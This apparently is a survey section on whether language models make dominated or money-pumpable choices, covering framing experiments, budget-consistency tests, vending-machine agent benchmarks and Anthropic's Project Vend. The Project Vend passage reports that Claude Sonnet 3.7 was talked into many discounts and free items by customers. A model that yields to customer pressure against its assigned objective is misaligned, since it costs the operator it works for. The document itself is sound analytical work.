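These profits are hypothetical because the models stated probabilities but never bought tickets. Their answers lead to a dominated combination only if we assume they would bet at the odds they state, and that assumption needs separate evidence. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a recent study by Yamin and colleagues found that the probabilities language models report don't fully explain their choices, so a model that says 60 percent might still refuse a 60-cent ticket.

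### Lives saved and lives lost

People often choose a sure option when a problem describes what they will save and a gamble when it describes what they will lose. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tests for this pattern in scenarios such as an outbreak that threatens 600 people. The sure option saves 200. The gamble has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The loss wording describes the same sure option as 400 people dying.

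The six models made 11,519 choices in all. In some runs they could first open information cards about such things as cost and side effects. The table gives the results for the original wording of each scenario and its mirror image, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Model | Chose sure option, gain wording | Chose sure option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
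| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Cards reduced the gap in five models, but this is weak evidence that information fixes the problem. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they may simply have pushed the models toward the sure option under both wordings.

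These are large reversals, and it is tempting to say that the models made dominated choices. They did not. Imagine two separate outbreaks, one described in each wording, with an independent gamble available for each:

| Outbreak in gain wording | Outbreak in loss wording | Total saved |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | Sure option | 400 for certain |
| Sure option | Gamble | 1/3: 800; 2/3: 200 |
| Gamble | Sure option | 1/3: 800; 2/3: 200 |
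| Gamble | Gamble | 1/9: 1,200; 4/9: 600; 4/9: 0 |

A model that follows the pattern ends up in the second row. Swapping its two choices moves it to the third row, which offers exactly the same chances. The reversal doesn't leave the model with a dominated gamble, because all four rows save 400 people on average and a dominating gamble always has a higher average.

A model that takes the sure option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording would end up with a dominated joint outcome if it gave something up for each choice. Suppose the sure option is $200 and the gamble has a one in three chance of paying $600. Under the gain wording, the model accepts a sure $199 rather than the gamble. Under the loss wording, it pays $1 to swap a sure $200 for the gamble. It ends with $198 plus whatever the gamble pays. The reverse choices would have left it with $200 plus the payoff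 of an identical gamble. The model's combination is stochastically dominated if the draws are independent, and statewise dominated if one draw settles both gambles.

Chandramouli and Gernand didn't vary the sure amount, so their results can't show whether the models would give up anything to get the option they chose. A model could be indifferent between the options and let the wording break the tie. The percentages measure only how often the models chose the sure option. Researchers could test this by lowering the sure amount under the gain wording, and raising it under the loss wording, until the model switched.

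The swap argument also requires the two problems to be identical. With cards available, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the scenario in which "400 people will die for certain". Chandramouli and Gernand note that this may not be exactly equivalent to a statement that 200 will be saved, which leaves the fate of the others unspecified. If that statement means "at least 200", there is a good reason to prefer the sure option in the version that uses it.

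The results may not apply to other models. All six answered without an extended reasoning step, and Chandramouli and Gernand report that Ge and colleagues compared twenty models in 2026 and found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of wording. A model may also be imitating behavior from an experiment described in its training data. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model chose the sure option 99 percent of the time under the gain wording and 38 percent under the loss wording. The gap was even larger for invented scenarios, so the model wasn't just repeating a published result. It might still have learned how people are supposed to behave in such experiments.

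### Consistent budgets and noisy rankings

Other researchers have asked language models to divide a budget between goods at different prices, then tested the purchases for the kind of contradiction we found in the cook who bought rice and beans at two shops. One common score, the *critical cost efficiency index*, is calculated by shrinking the buyer's budgets when judging what else she could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction of the original budgets that leaves no contradiction. The cook spent $10 at each shop and could have bought the other basket for $8, so her index is 0.8. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5, tested by Chen and colleagues in 2023, averaged more than 0.997 in each of four kinds of problem and did better than people. However, the test used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. He also cites a later finding that giving a model a professional role, such as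 "biotechnology expert", makes its choices less consistent.

A model with a perfect score could still choose dominated combinations. The other cook, who always spent half her money on rice and half on beans, made perfectly consistent purchases and still wasted $5 out of $20. A model that divided every budget in half would also score 1, and it would waste money in the same way if it shopped for one household in two separate calls. A model with a low score, however, loses nothing as long as its budgets are imaginary.

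Tests of rankings raise a different question, whether inconsistent answers are just random errors around one consistent ranking. Suppose a model picks onion over pineapple 80 percent of the time and pineapple over mushroom 70 percent of the time. If each topping had a fixed score and the model's choices varied only through the usual kind of random noise, it would pick onion over mushroom at least 80 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that the model gpt-oss-20b breaks this rule in moral dilemmas more often, and by more, than expected from noise around a single ranking. Differences in the prompt or the order of the options don't explain these violations.

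This is good evidence that the answers don't come from a single ranking, but it isn't a money pump. A model that picks onion over mushroom only 60 percent of the time breaks the rule but still usually prefers onion. To exploit the model, a trader would need a real cycle and would need the model to pay for each exchange. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues that constructs money pumps from models' circular rankings. He also reports that in 2026 Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the expected-utility axioms, though fewer when models used more reasoning.

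### The test that seems to be missing

Searches of preprints found no test of a language model on Tversky and Kahneman's pair of gambles, and none that checks a model's combined choices for stochastic dominance, though such tests may exist elsewhere. Andrews says that nobody appears to have run the related test of whether one set of probabilities and one utility function could explain all of a model's investments.

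Two studies come close to testing for a dominated combination of choices. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a question labeled "narrow framing", but it uses a different problem by Tversky and Kahneman, and its prompt tells the model to treat each scenario as completely separate, so a model that did so would be following instructions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asks whether a model would repeat an investment after losing the first one, and whether it would still make the investment after an unrelated loss of the same amount. Different answers suggest that the model keeps separate mental accounts for equal losses. But the two losses are alternative situations, so the two choices never produce a combined outcome that could be dominated.

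A suitable experiment would present the gambles in three ways:

- as two choices in separate calls;
- as two choices in one prompt, which says that both results will count;
- as one choice among the four totals.

The test would also need new amounts, since the original problem has been in textbooks for decades and a model may know the answer. If a model took A with D in one prompt but rejected the same total when it saw the four totals, we could conclude that it had bracketed narrowly. If it took A with D only in separate calls, we would learn little about its preferences, because it could not consider the two choices together.

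Showing a model every total works for four combinations but might not work for many more. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) found that models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families became less accurate as the number of options grew from 5 to 160. With 160 options, dividing them into small groups and then comparing the winners improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points in two of the tasks.

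### Agents that run a business

A system that runs a business for months can lose money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model operates a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the model often performs worse over long periods. Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a year, and a version called Arena has several agents compete, each with its own machine.

We can use the final balance of such a run to measure how far the agent fell short of the best score, if we know that score, but not to determine whether it chose a dominated combination. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending test, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. If one agent finishes the year $2,000 behind another, it may have stocked drinks that sold badly during a cool summer, which was a reasonable gamble. Or it may have paid one supplier $1.20 a can on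 a day when another would have delivered the same cans, just as quickly, for 90 cents. Only the overpayment was avoidable at no cost, and we would need the other supplier's price list as well as the agent's accounts to detect it.

*AutoVend* mentions one benchmark, Business Arena, that attributes gains and losses to particular actions. This is more useful than a final balance, but an action that lost money may still have been the best one available. In a simulation, researchers can also test the alternatives, which they can't do with a real taxi driver's shift. They can restart the run from the day of the decision, change one purchase and keep the customers' behavior the same. The original purchase was dominated if the change would have left the agent with more money, and no less of anything else, in every way the year could have gone from that day.

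Competition makes the outcome harder to judge. If all the agents in an Arena run cut their prices until none of them makes a profit, they all end up poorer than if they had kept prices high. Like the two prisoners, each may have done the best it could given what the others did.

The best-known accounts of a real business come from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The company let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Some of the losses look easy to avoid:

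- *Metal cubes.* The model quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold some for less than it had paid. To order a cube for a customer and sell it below cost is the same mistake as buying an umbrella for $6 and selling it for $5. The shop would have had more money and the same stock if it had refused the order. If it was clearing unsold cubes, though, a low price may have been the best it could get.
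- *The soft drink.* A customer offered $100 for a six-pack that cost $15 online, and the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave up $85 and got nothing in return, assuming the offer was serious. If the customer might have been joking, ordering the drinks risked $15, but the model could have removed that risk by asking for payment first.
- *Coke Zero.* The model charged $3 a can although employees could take the same drink from a nearby fridge for free. This was probably a bad use of space. Whether something else would have earned more depended on what customers wanted, so the result is only suboptimal.
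- *Discounts.* Customers talked the model into many discounts and a few free items. These reduced its profit but may have earned some goodwill, so the verdict depends on whether its objective included goodwill.

The cubes are the clearest case of an AI system incurring a dominated result. They don't show that its preferences were circular, because the result came from its failure to look up the cost, which it could easily have done. The case also involves only one model, from early 2025, and later models may not make the same mistakes.

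### Separate calls and random answers

We can fault a person for not combining two choices that appear on the same sheet of paper, but a language model that receives them in separate calls, with no shared memory, has no way to combine them. Fallucchi and Kaufmann test for narrow bracketing by checking whether a choice from one set of options varies with the other set. With separate calls, the model's choice can't vary this way except at random, so the design imposes narrow bracketing and can't show whether the model would bracket narrowly if it saw both choices.

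The missing memory matters for risky choices but not for forecasts. A system that drew all its answers from one consistent set of probabilities would assign 60 percent to a claim and 40 percent to its negation without knowing that anyone had asked about both. So the Dutch books in Andrews and Sarkar's study point to a fault in the forecasts themselves. But the square-root agent who gave up $22 had consistent preferences and would make the same choices in two separate calls. A cautious model with no memory can therefore produce dominated totals even if it answers every call perfectly.

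Random answers can also cause losses that resemble a money pump. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, which users can often adjust through a setting called *temperature*. Suppose a model likes two slices of pizza equally and receives 100 offers, in separate calls, to swap its slice for the other at a price of one cent. It should always refuse, but by chance it accepts 40 times. It ends up with its original slice and 40 cents less, so its choices are dominated, although its preferences contain no cycle. Repeating each question, as Andrews and Sarkar did, helps distinguish random errors from a stable inconsistency. The loss is real in either case, but a lower temperature could prevent losses caused by random errors.

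### Whether several calls are one agent

The tests assume that one agent made all the choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists' theory of revealed preference makes the same assumption, while tests of language models have to treat prompts as budgets and generated text as purchases. It adds that the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Andrews suggests giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within that role. He would still count different answers to paraphrases of the same problem as inconsistent.

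*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) explains why a well-trained model might give such answers. Suppose half the writers in its training data assert a claim and half deny it. Of those who assert it, 60 percent write formally, compared with 40 percent of those who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a 60 percent chance after a formal question and a 40 percent chance after an informal one. A trader can buy a ticket from the model for 40 cents after an informal question, sell it back for 60 cents after a formal one, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

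Dragonevskiy doesn't call this irrational, because in the training data the style of a passage is evidence about who wrote it and so about what comes next. It becomes a problem when a company uses the model to answer questions and treats the formal and informal versions as the same question. In his experiments with small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), a trader could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked by rewording or negating a question. Training against such a trader greatly reduced these profits. In the largest model, however, the improvement came with near-total confidence on most questions, so some of the consistency may be worth very little.

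In practice, who bears the result often matters more than whether the calls make up one agent. Suppose a company's software sells a spare laptop for $300 in one call and buys an identical one for $350 in another. The company has the same number of laptops and $50 less. Neither call determined both trades, but the company chose to run the calls separately and could have given both the same price list. If the calls had instead advised two strangers, one selling and one buying, nobody would have borne both results, so there would be no combination to criticize.

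If the company tells every call to maximize expected profit, and each one does, ignoring the other calls can't lead to a dominated total, because expected profits add up. If it tells every call to be careful with money, each may pay to avoid a risk that hardly affects the company as a whole. Knowing the assigned objective helps us measure the shortfall against what the company wants, but we still can't infer what the model prefers. Anthropic suggested that training to be helpful had made its shopkeeper too willing to grant customers' requests. If so, the discounts show a conflict between the model's training and its assignment.

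### Verdicts

| Evidence | Systems | Inconsistent answers | Dominated combination someone could build | Dominated result incurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast checks by Paleka and colleagues | o1-mini and seven other models from 2024 | Yes, partly from wording or randomness | Yes, if the models would bet at their stated odds | No, since nobody traded |
| Stock forecasts by Andrews and Sarkar | Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, but almost none for GPT-OSS-120B with all questions in one query | Yes, on the same condition | No, since nobody traded |
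| Framing study by Chandramouli and Gernand | Six models without extended reasoning | Yes | Only if the models would pay for each choice, which nobody tested | No |
| Budget choices reported by Andrews | GPT-3.5 | Very few | Possible even with consistent choices | No, since the budgets were imaginary |
| *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* | gpt-oss-20b | Yes, beyond noise around one ranking | Not shown without a cycle and a willingness to pay | No |
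| Tversky and Kahneman's pair, or stochastic dominance in combined choices | No suitable test found | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Vending-Bench* | Agents running a simulated vending machine | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown, since final balances show only a shortfall |
| Anthropic's *Project Vend*, metal cubes | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Bought at one price and sold at a lower one | Yes | Probably, through failure to check the cost |
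| Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Coke Zero and discounts | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not shown | Not shown | No, merely suboptimal for a shop meant to make a profit |
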